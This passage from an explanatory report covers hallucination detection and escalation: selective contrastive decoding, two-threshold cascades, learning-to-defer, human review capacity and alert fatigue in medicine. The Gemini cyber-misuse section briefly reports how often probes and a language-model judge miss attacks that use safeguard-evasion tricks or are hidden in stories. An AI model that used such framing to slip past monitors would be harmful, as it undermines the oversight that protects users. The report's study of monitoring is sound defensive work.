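The test covered only small models and short questions, and each attempt changed one layer at one position. The probes were also weak, with AUCs of 0.58 to 0.73, so the directions may have been poor. Roy and colleagues note that changing several layers or positions might work better. They also cite an earlier method, Inference-Time Intervention, that steered models towards more truthful answers on TruthfulQA.

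A result of exactly zero is a little odd. Roy and colleagues report the same result even when word choice was partly random, where we would expect a few wrong answers to become right by luck. Perhaps the intervention hardly changed the answers. The experiment is a good reason not to rely on this simple form of steering, but it doesn't show that steering can't work.

Roy and colleagues conclude that a system should pair detection with abstention, retrieval or some other response. For a flagged citation, that means looking up the case if possible and withdrawing the citation if it can't be found. Asking the model for a replacement from memory is likely to produce another invented case.

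### Intervening only when the risk is high

The best direct comparison between selective and constant correction comes from models that describe pictures. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HALMES*, studied descriptions that mention objects not in the picture. They used contrastive decoding, a family of methods that change the score of each possible next token. In a typical version, the model calculates the scores twice, once with the real picture and once with a distorted copy:

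adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with the real picture − α × score with the distorted picture

A word that still scores well when the picture is distorted probably comes more from patterns learned in training than from the picture, so the method lowers its probability.

Contrastive methods normally adjust every token, which can damage a description that would have been correct. When Qwen3-VL-8B described 500 pictures with ordinary sampling, 33.6% of its sentences mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture. Four of the five contrastive methods raised that rate, to between 35.4% and 38.8%.

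HALMES instead applies the adjustment only when a small classifier finds a risky pattern in the model's attention over recent tokens. With this trigger, all five methods did better than ordinary sampling, at 29.0% to 31.8%. In most settings, it fixed about 60% of the descriptions that constant adjustment had made worse, but it also spoiled some that constant adjustment had improved. But beam search, another standard way of choosing words, also did well without any contrastive method, at 30.8%.

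Hu and colleagues also triggered the adjustment at random to check whether adjusting fewer tokens was enough. On 100 pictures, averaged over the five methods, 37.0% of sentences mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture when there was no adjustment, and 36.4% did with constant adjustment. Adjusting a random 70% of tokens gave 36.9%, while HALMES, which was active about as often, gave 32.4%, so the timing of the adjustments mattered as well as their number.

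Hu and colleagues also compared limits on the false positive rate, each time choosing the thresholds with the highest recall within the limit. The share of descriptions with a nonexistent object was 31% with a 5% limit, 46% with a 10% limit and 49% with a 15% limit, so catching more of the risky passages didn't make up for the extra false alarms.

The size of that difference is uncertain for two reasons. The published rates are all whole percentages, which suggests a sample of about 100 pictures. The rate also rose from 31% to as much as 46% when the 5% limit stayed the same and only the gap between the thresholds for starting and stopping the adjustment changed.

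Results on other tests were also mixed. On AMBER, another set of pictures, HALMES reduced the share of descriptions with errors in seven of ten combinations of model and method, left it unchanged in one and increased it in two. The trigger was active about 70% of the time, so the experiments compare frequent intervention with constant intervention. A trigger that fires on only a few claims in a memo might perform differently.

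## When should a stronger model or a person take over the case?

Escalation is most useful for cases the detector can't settle, as long as the stronger model or person has information that the first model lacked. A stronger model with search often has that information and can check many cases, but human reviewers can check far fewer. If a service produces a million responses a day, 2% of them fabricated, and its staff can review 2,000 a day, they can catch at most a tenth of the fabrications.

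### Two thresholds instead of one

In a cascade, a cheap detector decides the clear cases and sends the unclear ones to a costlier judge. This takes two thresholds, t₁ and t₂, on the detector's score s:

- If s ≤ t₁, let the statement through.
- If t₁ < s < t₂, use the costlier judge's decision.
- If s ≥ t₂, treat the statement as fabricated.

Moving the thresholds apart sends more cases to the second judge. When they are equal, the cascade becomes an ordinary detector with one threshold.

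The table applies this to the LoRA probe at a base rate of 5%, again assuming bell-shaped scores. The chance of fabrication reaches 10% at the lower threshold and 50% at the upper one.

| Score, for 10,000 statements | Fabricated | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Up to t₁ | 150 | 8,645 |
| Between t₁ and t₂ | 220 | 798 |
| t₂ or higher | 130 | 57 |

Suppose the second judge catches 90% of the fabrications it receives and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound statements. The cascade then catches 328 of the 500 fabrications, or 66%, and flags 97 sound statements, or 1%. With a single threshold and the same false positive rate, the probe alone would catch about 32%. Sending a tenth of the statements to a second judge therefore roughly doubles recall. But even a better second judge would miss the 150 fabrications in the first row, because they never reach it.

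### The Gemini cascade

The best-documented cascade of this kind detects cyber misuse rather than fabrication. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind trained to recognise prompts asking for help with cyberattacks. The judge that required more compute was a language model, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to classify the prompt.

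Each system's score was a weighted average of its error rates on several test sets. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary harmless traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. A 1% false alarm rate on ordinary traffic therefore counted as much as missing 10% of attacks.

To choose the thresholds, they started by sending every case to the language model. They then handed cases back to the probe from both ends of the score range, beginning with those that added the least error per model call avoided. The two thresholds could be at different distances from the middle of the range.

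The chosen probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, and Flash had 2.04%. Sending about 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower error than either alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. The 8% and one-fiftieth figures may describe different settings, since sending 8% of equally long prompts to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all.

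Most of the error bars overlap, so the gain in accuracy is uncertain, but the saving is much clearer. Beyond a certain point, sending more cases to the language model increased the error, and the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro was no better than Flash as the second judge.

A cascade can do better than either part alone because the parts make different mistakes. The probe missed 2% of attacks that used known tricks for getting around safeguards, while Flash missed 9%. When the attack was hidden in a story, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%.

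McKenzie and colleagues found something similar with their probes for high-stakes conversations. They took the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median, sent them to a language model, and averaged the two scores. This improved results even when the language model was a worse detector than the probe.

### Does this work for fabrications?

The two thresholds and most of the cost argument also apply to fabrication, but missed cases and false alarms should be weighted differently. Most of the traffic a misuse monitor checks is harmless, so false alarms can annoy many customers. In a lawyer's memo, a missed fabrication is usually worse than an unnecessary check, so t₁ should be lower to send more cases to the second judge.

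A bigger difference is that a stronger model can usually find signs of an attack by reading the prompt more carefully, but it can't confirm that a case cited in a memo exists by rereading the memo. It has to know the case or look it up.

Without search, a stronger model may make the same mistake as the first one. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (2025) notes that small and large models tend to fail on the same questions. When the small model could abstain on questions that the large one would probably also decline, on average costs fell by 13.0% and errors by 5.0%, while abstentions rose by 4.1%.

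The same correlation makes fabrications harder to catch. If the second judge in the earlier example classifies half of the 220 fabrications it receives as real, it catches at most 110, and the cascade's recall falls from 66% to 48%. Any stronger model used to check citations should therefore be able to search a legal database.

The second judge also has to be better than the detector on the cases it receives, and it may not be. Rathmayr and colleagues prompted their observer models to judge whether an answer contained anything the documents didn't support. The verdicts had an AUC of 0.42 to 0.73, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 for probes on the same models' activations. The models had at most 14 billion parameters and the researchers tried only one prompt, so a frontier model would probably do much better. Still, an operator should test the second judge on the detector's uncertain cases before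 letting it overrule the detector.

Their paper also tests routing for fabrications directly. The first detector, LettuceDetect, reads only the text and marks unsupported words. When it was uncertain, the probe's score replaced its own. This raised the AUC by 0.019 to 0.029, but at the best threshold it lowered F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, by 0.026 to 0.042. The two detectors' scores were on different scales, and no single threshold suited both.

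Averaging the two scores for every answer worked better, with an AUC of 0.924 compared with 0.864 for LettuceDetect alone. Each detector takes at most about 0.2 seconds, so skipping one saved little time. A cascade makes more sense when the second judge is far slower or more expensive. The Gemini version also avoids mixing scales, because its second judge returns a decision instead of a score.

### Adding a person at the end

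Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, extend the cascade to a person. A small model answers first, a larger one takes over if confidence is low, and a person gets the question if the confidence estimate is itself too uncertain. The system adjusts its thresholds to minimise

risk = P(wrong answer delivered) + λ_c × average computing cost + λ_a × P(referral to a person)

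In the main test, λ_a was 0.1, so a referral counted a tenth as much as a wrong answer. The models were versions of Llama with 1 and 8 billion parameters.

Having the larger model check the small model's answer before deciding whether to write a new one helped on science questions, because reading an answer takes less computing than writing one. On easy school science questions, the best such check more than doubled the accuracy gained per unit of extra computing, compared with using the larger model without a check. On harder science questions, the improvement was 38%. The check didn't measurably improve results on two sets of medical exam questions, and having the small model check its own answers didn't help on any of the four sets.

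In a simulation of 1,000 questions from each of four sets, the three-stage system had lower total risk than either model alone on three of them. The benchmark's answer key stood in for the person, so referrals always produced the right answer.

Real reviewers make mistakes, and the decision to use them should allow for this. Let p be the chance that a statement is fabricated, L the loss from delivering a fabrication, and C the cost of a review. The reviewer misses a share m of fabrications and wrongly rejects a share h of sound statements, each at a loss of B. Review is better than delivering the statement unchecked when

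p × (1 − m) × L > C + (1 − p) × h × B

The left side is the expected loss avoided, and the right side is the cost of the review plus the expected harm from wrong rejections.

Suppose a fabrication costs $100, a review $5 and a wrong rejection $10. A perfect reviewer is worth using when p, the probability that the statement is fabricated, is above 5%. If the reviewer misses 20% of fabrications and rejects 5% of sound statements, p must be above 6.8%. If the reviewer misses half of fabrications and still rejects 5% of sound statements, p must be above 10.9%.

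At a base rate of 5%, a statement flagged by the LoRA probe has a 27% chance of being fabricated, so even the worst of these reviewers is worth using. At 1%, the chance is about 7%, and the middle reviewer barely breaks even. The rule compares review only with doing nothing. The cost lines in the earlier section on thresholds show how a cheap search can beat both.

### Learning where the person does better

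A threshold on p doesn't account for differences between reviewers or subjects. Suppose a model gets 30% of tax questions and 10% of criminal law questions wrong, while the available reviewers get 35% and 1% wrong. The threshold would send the tax questions to the reviewers, although only the criminal law answers would improve.

Learning-to-defer methods train a system to recognize cases that an expert, either a person or another model, would handle better. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) traces the idea to work from 2018 and credits the modern form to Mozannar and Sontag (2020), who treated "pass this to the expert" as one more answer the classifier could choose.

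One-stage methods train the model and the deferral rule together, while two-stage methods train only the rule and leave the model unchanged. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) points out that often only finished models are available, which favours the two-stage approach. People deploying a large language model are usually in this situation.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that adds a queue for the expert. The model answers each question 20 times, and the system uses the share of matching answers as a confidence score. The system starts with no data on how accurate the model is at each level of confidence. It gets that data only from the questions it sends to the expert, and only after the expert has handled them.

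The best policy is to defer when the expected penalty for an error is greater than the marginal penalty for review, including the delay to other questions. In the main simulation, the penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. Each round, one question arrived and the expert had a 35% chance of finishing one.

If the expert answered instantly, the system should defer whenever the model's accuracy was below 75%. With this slower expert, the cut-off is at most 69% when the queue is empty and falls as the queue grows, so a busy reviewer should get only the cases where the model is least likely to be right.

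If the model's first few answers at some confidence level happen to be right, a system that learns this way may stop deferring questions at that level and never correct its overestimate of the model's accuracy. The algorithm avoids this by using a deliberately low estimate of accuracy until it has enough evidence.

The simulation covered 100,000 questions for each combination of model and dataset. On the two mathematics sets, treating agreement as a calibrated probability often worked about as well as using a learning algorithm. But on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, a model with 4 billion parameters was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 answers agreed. Trusting agreement there led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best learning algorithm.

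The simulated expert was always right, and the system saw only the confidence level, not the question. The system could therefore learn where the model was weak, but not that reviewers were better at some subjects than others.

### Costs and reasons in content moderation

*LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) studies escalation in content moderation, where a language model judges whether a post or video breaks a platform's rules. A small classifier predicts whether that judgement is correct. It uses the probabilities of the model's possible labels, the model's stated confidence, and whether the model labelled the case inconclusive. These signals all come from the model's output, so the method doesn't need activations. A probe's score could presumably be another input, but the study doesn't test this.

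The researchers chose the threshold to minimise

cost = c_mis × (errors trusted) + (c_rev − c_mis) × (errors escalated) + c_rev × (correct labels escalated)

Here c_rev is the cost of a review, based on the reviewer's time and pay, and c_mis is the cost of a missed error, based on the business lost when customers leave. The ratio c_rev/c_mis was about 0.64.

For all seven models tested on text posts, this cost was 29% to 71% lower than with the best single signal, such as the probability of the top label. For the nine models tested on videos in 12 languages, the reduction ranged from roughly zero to 44%.

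These percentages overstate the actual savings. The formula adds c_mis to the total cost for a missed error and subtracts c_mis for a caught one, so it counts the benefit of catching an error twice. Escalating therefore breaks even when the chance of error is 32%. If the total included only the costs of reviews and missed errors, escalating would break even at 64%.

We can calculate the total cost from the published scores for GPT-4o-mini. Of 900 labels for text posts, 150 were wrong. The system escalated 148 labels, including 105 of the wrong ones, and missed the other 45 errors. If a missed error costs 1 and a review costs 0.64, the total is 140, compared with 150 for trusting every label and 245 for the best single signal. The classifier is therefore much better than the simpler signals, but it saves only 7% compared with having no reviewers.

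That is mostly because a review costs nearly two thirds as much as an error. For a lawyer who spends five minutes checking a citation before filing it, a review costs far less relative to an error, so it should be much more valuable.

For fabrications, the study's most useful idea may be to record why a case is uncertain. The model could answer "inconclusive evidence", for instance when a transcript was missing, or "inconclusive definition", when the rules didn't cover the case. Bachar and colleagues suggest sending the first kind to senior reviewers and using the second to improve the rules. Leaving out these labels raised costs, most visibly for two of the Gemini models.

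For the lawyer's memo, missing evidence might mean that no database search has found the case. Someone with access to more databases could settle that. An unclear rule might mean that the case exists but supports the argument only loosely, and nobody has decided whether that counts as an error. Another search wouldn't help, but a written rule would settle all similar questions. A probe's score can't tell missing evidence from an unclear rule, so the system would need to use a separate classifier or ask the model.

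### How many cases can people review?

Suppose a service writes 1,000,000 responses a day and 2% of them contain a fabrication. Its detector has 50% recall at a 1% false positive rate. Each day it flags 10,000 of the 20,000 fabricated responses and 9,800 of the 980,000 sound ones, or 19,800 in total. Reviewing them at five minutes each takes 1,650 hours, a full day's work for about 206 people.

If the staff can review only 2,000 responses, the service can raise the threshold until only 2,000 cross it. The right-hand column shows the result, again assuming that the scores follow a bell curve.

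| | Review every flag | Review the 2,000 highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.013% |
| Recall | 50% | 9% |
| Precision | 51% | 93% |
| Hours of review per day | 1,650 | 167 |

A better detector would barely help, because reviewers can check only 2,000 cases. Even with a perfect detector, they would catch only 2,000 of the 20,000 fabrications, or 10%. Keeping the original threshold and reviewing 2,000 flags at random would be worse, catching about 1,010 fabrications, or 5%.

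Reviewing the highest-scoring responses probably isn't the best use of the reviewers' time either. Since 93% of those responses are fabricated, the system could withhold them all automatically and lose only about 130 sound ones. The reviewers could then take cases where the score is less conclusive and an error would do serious harm.

Another option is to put a stronger model with search between the detector and the reviewers. If it settled nine out of ten of the original 19,800 flags, 1,980 would be left for people, just within the limit. The reviewers would then see only the hardest cases, so five minutes each might be too little. (The next section covers how reviewers' attention declines when many of the flags are false.)

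### Why people can't review a live chat

Without a higher threshold or an automatic check, 17,800 flags would still be unreviewed at the end of the first day. Reviewers taking cases in order would need almost nine more days to clear them, and new flags would keep arriving.

Delays are a problem even when there are enough reviewers on average. If cases arrive at random and vary in length, a lone reviewer who is busy 90% of the time takes an average of 50 minutes to return a five-minute case. A large team would have shorter queues, but the review itself would still take five minutes. That is too long for someone in a live chat who expects an answer within seconds, though a lawyer whose memo is due tomorrow could wait.

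A hospital in Bangalore combined fast answers with expert review in CataractBot, a chatbot for people having cataract surgery and their relatives. Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues studied it for 24 weeks (*Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment*, 2024). The bot answered in about nine seconds and marked the answer as unverified. A doctor or patient coordinator then confirmed or corrected it. If nobody did so within three hours, the question also went to a second expert.

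This gives the user an immediate answer, but the user may act on a wrong one before the correction arrives. The system sent every answer to a medical or logistical question for review, whether or not the answer seemed uncertain. Seven experts could handle this because the 318 users sent only 1,992 messages, about 12 a day.

The experts corrected 15% of the medical answers and 28% of the logistical ones. The researchers found hallucinations in only five queries, and 76% of the corrections added new information, so a fabrication detector would have missed most of what the experts fixed. The bot replied "I don't know" to 9.3% of medical questions and 23.3% of logistical ones, often because its documents didn't cover the subject or the answer depended on the patient's records.

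ASHABot, a similar system for community health workers in Rajasthan, sends only the "I don't know" cases to staff. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, 2024) reports a pilot in which test users asked 374 questions. The bot couldn't answer 75 of them (20%), mostly because of translation and transcription errors. Testers marked 9 of the other 299 answers as inaccurate and 17 as incomplete, and under this rule none of those 26 would have reached a person.

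Neither system uses a white-box detector to decide what to escalate, and apparently Felix, a text-message chatbot for orthopaedic patients recovering from surgery, didn't either. *Utility and Safety of Artificial Intelligence for Patient‐Initiated Contact After Functional Rhinoplasty* summarises a pilot by Dwyer and colleagues with 26 patients, in which Felix handled only 31% of questions without the care team. At that rate, the service in the earlier example would send its staff 690,000 questions a day.

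Even a modest escalation rate can mean a lot of work when each case needs several people. ASHABot sends each unanswered question to several nurse-midwives, who supervise the health workers, and combines their replies into a consensus. It asks more midwives if fewer than three give a relevant reply or the vote is tied. The pilot's 75 unanswered questions would therefore have needed at least 225 replies. In a later field study with 15 midwives, most learned something from answering, but they worried about the extra work and being held accountable for their answers.

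## What happens to human reviewers who receive many false alarms?

People who receive many alarms tend to act on a smaller share of them, and some start dismissing them without reading them. This is called alert fatigue. Most of the evidence comes from medicine and laboratory psychology, and none of the studies below tested people who review flags from a white-box detector.

Whether the findings apply to reviewers of flagged citations depends on how similar their work is to a doctor's. Both see a long run of similar alarms, many of them false, and have little time for each. But a drug alert interrupts a doctor who is busy with something else, while a full-time reviewer does nothing but check flags. A doctor can also sometimes correctly dismiss an alert within a second, knowing that the patient has taken the drug before without trouble, but a reviewer usually has to look up a court case to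 find out whether it exists. The medical evidence therefore probably fits a lawyer who sees flags while finishing a memo better than it fits a team of full-time reviewers.

### How often doctors dismiss alerts

Many hospitals use software that checks each prescription against rules about allergies, doses and drug combinations. If a rule matches, the doctor sees an alert and can change the prescription or override the alert and proceed. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies, in which the average override rate ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%.

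Doctors override drug-allergy alerts especially often. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) cites a study of two university hospitals where the rate was 91%. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports that doctors and other prescribers at a hospital in Alabama overrode 98.9% of 101,492 such alerts in 2023.

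The rate was lower in the emergency department of a hospital in Seoul, where doctors overrode 63.8% of 102,887 alerts of all kinds (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020, *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*). The software showed each alert as a line of text beside the prescription and let the doctor continue without responding. Doctors overrode 57% of alerts for the most seriously ill patients and 69% for the least seriously ill, so they don't seem to have ignored the alerts altogether.

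### Why a high override rate doesn't prove harm

An override rate counts every dismissal, including the correct ones. In many of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, pharmacists or doctors later read the patients' records and judged whether each override was appropriate. The share they judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. The table gives four examples from the review, and its last column combines the override rate with the share judged appropriate.

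| Type of alert | Override rate | Overrides judged appropriate | Wrong overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy, hospital inpatients | 83% | 97% | 3 |
| Dose, intensive care | 93% | 89% | 10 |
| Drug combination, outpatients | 60% | 12% | 53 |
| Dose for patients with kidney problems, outpatients | 78% | 29% | 55 |

The drug-combination alerts have the lowest override rate in the table, yet doctors wrongly dismissed more than half of them. An operator who tracks only how often reviewers dismiss flags can't tell fatigue from good judgement. At a base rate of 5%, a perfect reviewer would dismiss 73% of the LoRA probe's flags, because that share of them is false.

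Inappropriate overrides can hurt patients. Only five of the 23 studies looked at harm from drugs, and all five reported more of it after such overrides. But Légat and colleagues found just one study of patient outcomes for allergy alerts, and in that study overridden alerts seldom led to harm.

The Alabama figures suggest that doctors were dismissing alerts automatically. In 70% of the alerts, the patient had received the same drug before, which is often a good reason to override. But doctors also overrode 98.8% of alerts for patients with no record of having had the drug, and 98.5% of alerts where the recorded allergy could be life-threatening. Doctors at the hospital told the researchers informally that they often expect a false alert and pick a meaningless reason to get past it. Still, 90% of the alerts were for a drug related to the one the patient was allergic to, not the same drug,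 so many of the fast dismissals may have been right.

### Overload or desensitisation?

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations of alert fatigue in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. The first is overload, where people get so many alerts, many of them uninformative, that they can't pick out the ones that matter. The second is desensitisation, where an alert loses its effect as people see it repeatedly. The remedy for overload is to send fewer alerts, but changing how the alerts look might be enough to fix desensitisation.

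One study used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, who had received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. If that effect compounds, three more reminders per visit would cut the acceptance rate to about a third of what it was.

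About a quarter of the reminders were repeats for the same patient in the same year, and each five-percentage-point rise in that share was associated with a 10% fall in acceptance. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference to acceptance.

To test for desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65. That drop probably had another cause, since patients who came later in the season were more likely to have been vaccinated elsewhere.

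The data therefore favoured overload, but they aren't conclusive. The study compared clinicians with one another, and those who received more reminders may have differed in other ways. Clinicians who received more drug alerts accepted more reminders, which counts against the overload account. Six reminders is also a small sample, and the clinicians already saw thousands a year, so they may have become desensitised before the study began.

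Other studies disagree too. Ancker and colleagues cite a review that found no link between the number of alerts and the override rate, and a study in which responses to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) later analysed 2.7 million alerts from across the Seoul hospital. Overrides began to climb after about a year, and doctors' rates were on average 4.9 points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. The rise was larger for doctors who received more alerts, which fits either explanation. The study had no comparison group, so changes in the software's rules could also have contributed.

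### False alarms can reduce trust in silence

Psychologists distinguish two ways of trusting an alarm. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means not checking when it is silent. In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this with 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006; journal version 2007). The students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures, which occurred in half of the 80 trials. One group had no automated aid and another had a perfect one. A third group's aid caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms. The fourth group's aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

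Students with the false-alarm aid were worse at distinguishing failures from normal readings than students with no aid. They reported 93% of the real failures but also accepted 35% of the false alarms, so accepting false alarms hurt their performance more than ignoring real ones did.

These students also tracked the ball worse than the perfect-aid group, even on trials when their aid stayed silent. They apparently still checked the gauge on those trials, although they had no need to because the aid's silence was always correct. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had earlier recorded pilots' eye movements in simulated drone flights (*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*) and found that frequent false alarms drew pilots' attention towards the gauges and away from their other tasks.

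*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) partly replicated the result with 60 students who searched blurred pictures for the digit 3. Before each picture, a red cue signalled a target or a green cue signalled none. In the two groups that tested the effect of false alarms, green cues were right 90% of the time. Students gave weight to the green cues when red cues were right 95% of the time, but gave them none when red cues were right only 75% of the time. Making the green cues less accurate had no measurable effect on how students responded to the red ones.

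Wiczorek and colleagues also cite an experiment by Gérard and Manzey with a different pattern. A few misses sharply reduced reliance, while compliance dropped only after precision had fallen further.

At a base rate of 5%, the LoRA probe's precision is 27%, far below the 75% at which these students stopped trusting the green cue. A lawyer who reacted the same way would recheck every citation in the memo, flagged or not. That might catch some fabrications the probe misses, but the probe would no longer save any time.

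### People miss more errors when errors are rare

Low precision may cause reviewers to miss real fabrications even when they keep trying to find them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people search cluttered pictures for a target. Participants missed 7% of targets when 50% of the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found a similar effect in breast cancer screening. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers that the researchers had mixed into their normal workload, where cancer is rare. In a test session where half the cases had cancer, radiologists missed 12% of the same cancers.

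The effect doesn't always appear. Gur and colleagues (2003) varied the share of chest images with an abnormality between 2% and 28% and found no significant difference in radiologists' accuracy. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect disappeared when people could correct their previous answer, which suggests that some misses were hasty key presses. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that the effect persisted despite corrections in a harder search through simulated luggage.

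The rarity of fabrications could well affect whether a reviewer bothers to search for a flagged case, especially at a base rate of 1%, where only about one flag in fourteen is correct. It shouldn't affect the result much once the reviewer types the case name into a legal database, because checking a citation isn't a visual search.

### When reviewers trust the detector too much

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and stop checking what the detector hasn't flagged. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes over-reliance on automation as a recognised source of bad outcomes.

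Over-reliance seems to depend on what people expect. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, students who knew that their aid missed many failures caught 95% of them. Real reviewers may have much less warning that their detector misses fabrications. At a base rate of 5%, only 1.6% of the statements that the LoRA probe doesn't flag are fabricated, so a lawyer could skip checking the unflagged citations in several memos before anything went wrong. Over-reliance is therefore probably a bigger danger with a good detector or a reliable model, because unflagged statements are then rarely fabricated.

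People can also over-rely on an alarm by accepting bad advice that comes with it. *Safety of a large language model based clinical decision support* (2026) describes a tool that advised clinicians on their notes. Its advice was actively harmful in 115 encounters (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of all encounters, so they were not accepting all of the tool's advice.

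### Sepsis alarms in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and many hospitals use software meant to predict it early. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used model from Epic, a large supplier of hospital records software, at a hospital in Michigan. The model had an AUC of 0.63. It flagged 18% of all hospitalised patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis, and only about 12% of its alerts were correct.

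Epic has since revised the model, so these figures describe an old version. The study measured only the model's accuracy, not how staff responded. It still shows that a detector can produce many false alarms and miss most of its targets at the same time.

Later results with another system were better. Henry, Adams and colleagues (2022) studied TREWS, a sepsis alarm, in five hospitals. Clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those. In a companion study, patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours were less likely to die than patients whose alert went unconfirmed for longer. The researchers did not randomly assign patients to faster or slower responses, so the alarm may not explain the whole difference. But clinicians evidently kept evaluating alerts even though most turned out to be wrong. This is mildly encouraging for a detector with a precision of about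 a third.

### The Penda Health clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes for mistakes during a visit. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinician who referred an infant with a whooshing heart sound to a specialist after the tool double-checked her work. The specialist confirmed a heart problem that the clinician says she would have missed on any other day.

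The tool is a language model that checks people, not a probe that checks a language model. It is relevant here because Penda spent a lot of effort on limiting interruptions. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe three levels of alert:

- Green is a tick that means no concerns.
- Yellow is a ringing bell that the clinician can open or ignore.
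- Red is a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, although the decision remains theirs.

Penda set the thresholds by describing each alert level in the model's instructions and giving examples, since there was no numerical score to adjust. Missing vital signs, such as temperature or blood pressure, always deserved a red alert. Gaps in the patient's history triggered too many red alerts at first, so Penda relaxed that rule, even though those alerts were reasonable. It also stopped the tool from requesting tests that the clinics couldn't do.

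Some of the problems had little to do with thresholds. In early testing, acknowledging one red alert could trigger another check of half-finished notes and produce a chain of pop-ups. Clinicians also waited after each entry in case an alert was coming, so Penda added the green tick. Alerts sometimes arrived too late to be useful, so engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds.

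The study covered 39,849 visits in early 2025. Penda gave the tool to about half of its clinicians and ran it silently for the rest, logging the alerts they would have seen. At first, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, although Penda's reviewers considered the alerts generally sound. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the clinicians and showed each clinician how they compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

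In that second period, independent doctors who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. Clinicians knew that Penda was tracking their unresolved alerts, so some may have learned to write notes that satisfied the tool. The independent doctors' ratings are only a partial check on this because they were based on those notes.

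Even when a visit ended green for treatment, the doctors found treatment errors 34% of the time, compared with 68% for visits that ended red. The doctors often disagreed with one another about what counted as an error.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of the tool with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it, a difference that was not significant. Failures were rare, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. However, experts rated the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes more highly in the group with the tool.

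An expert panel in the trial also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinician's decision unjustified in 71.6%. False alarms can't explain most of the failure to follow the advice fully. The trial added no incentives to use the tool. Advice may also be hard to follow once a clinician has explained the next steps to the patient, a problem Penda had noticed in its own testing. So even good alarms may need a workflow that leaves people time to act on them.

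### Which remedies have the best evidence?

The best-supported remedy is to send fewer, more specific alarms. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where the share of alerts that pharmacists overrode fell modestly, from 93% to 86%, after it retired irrelevant ones. Masud and colleagues estimate that their hospital might safely suppress 52–70% of its allergy alerts because the patients had already taken the drug. Nobody has tested whether this would be safe, or whether doctors would start reading the remaining alerts.

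Repeated alerts are probably the easiest to remove. In the New York records, after clinicians had overridden a reminder, they overrode 88% of its repeats for the same patient. For drug alerts, they overrode 99.9% of repeats. If a lawyer has confirmed a citation in the first draft of a memo, the system should not flag it again in the second.

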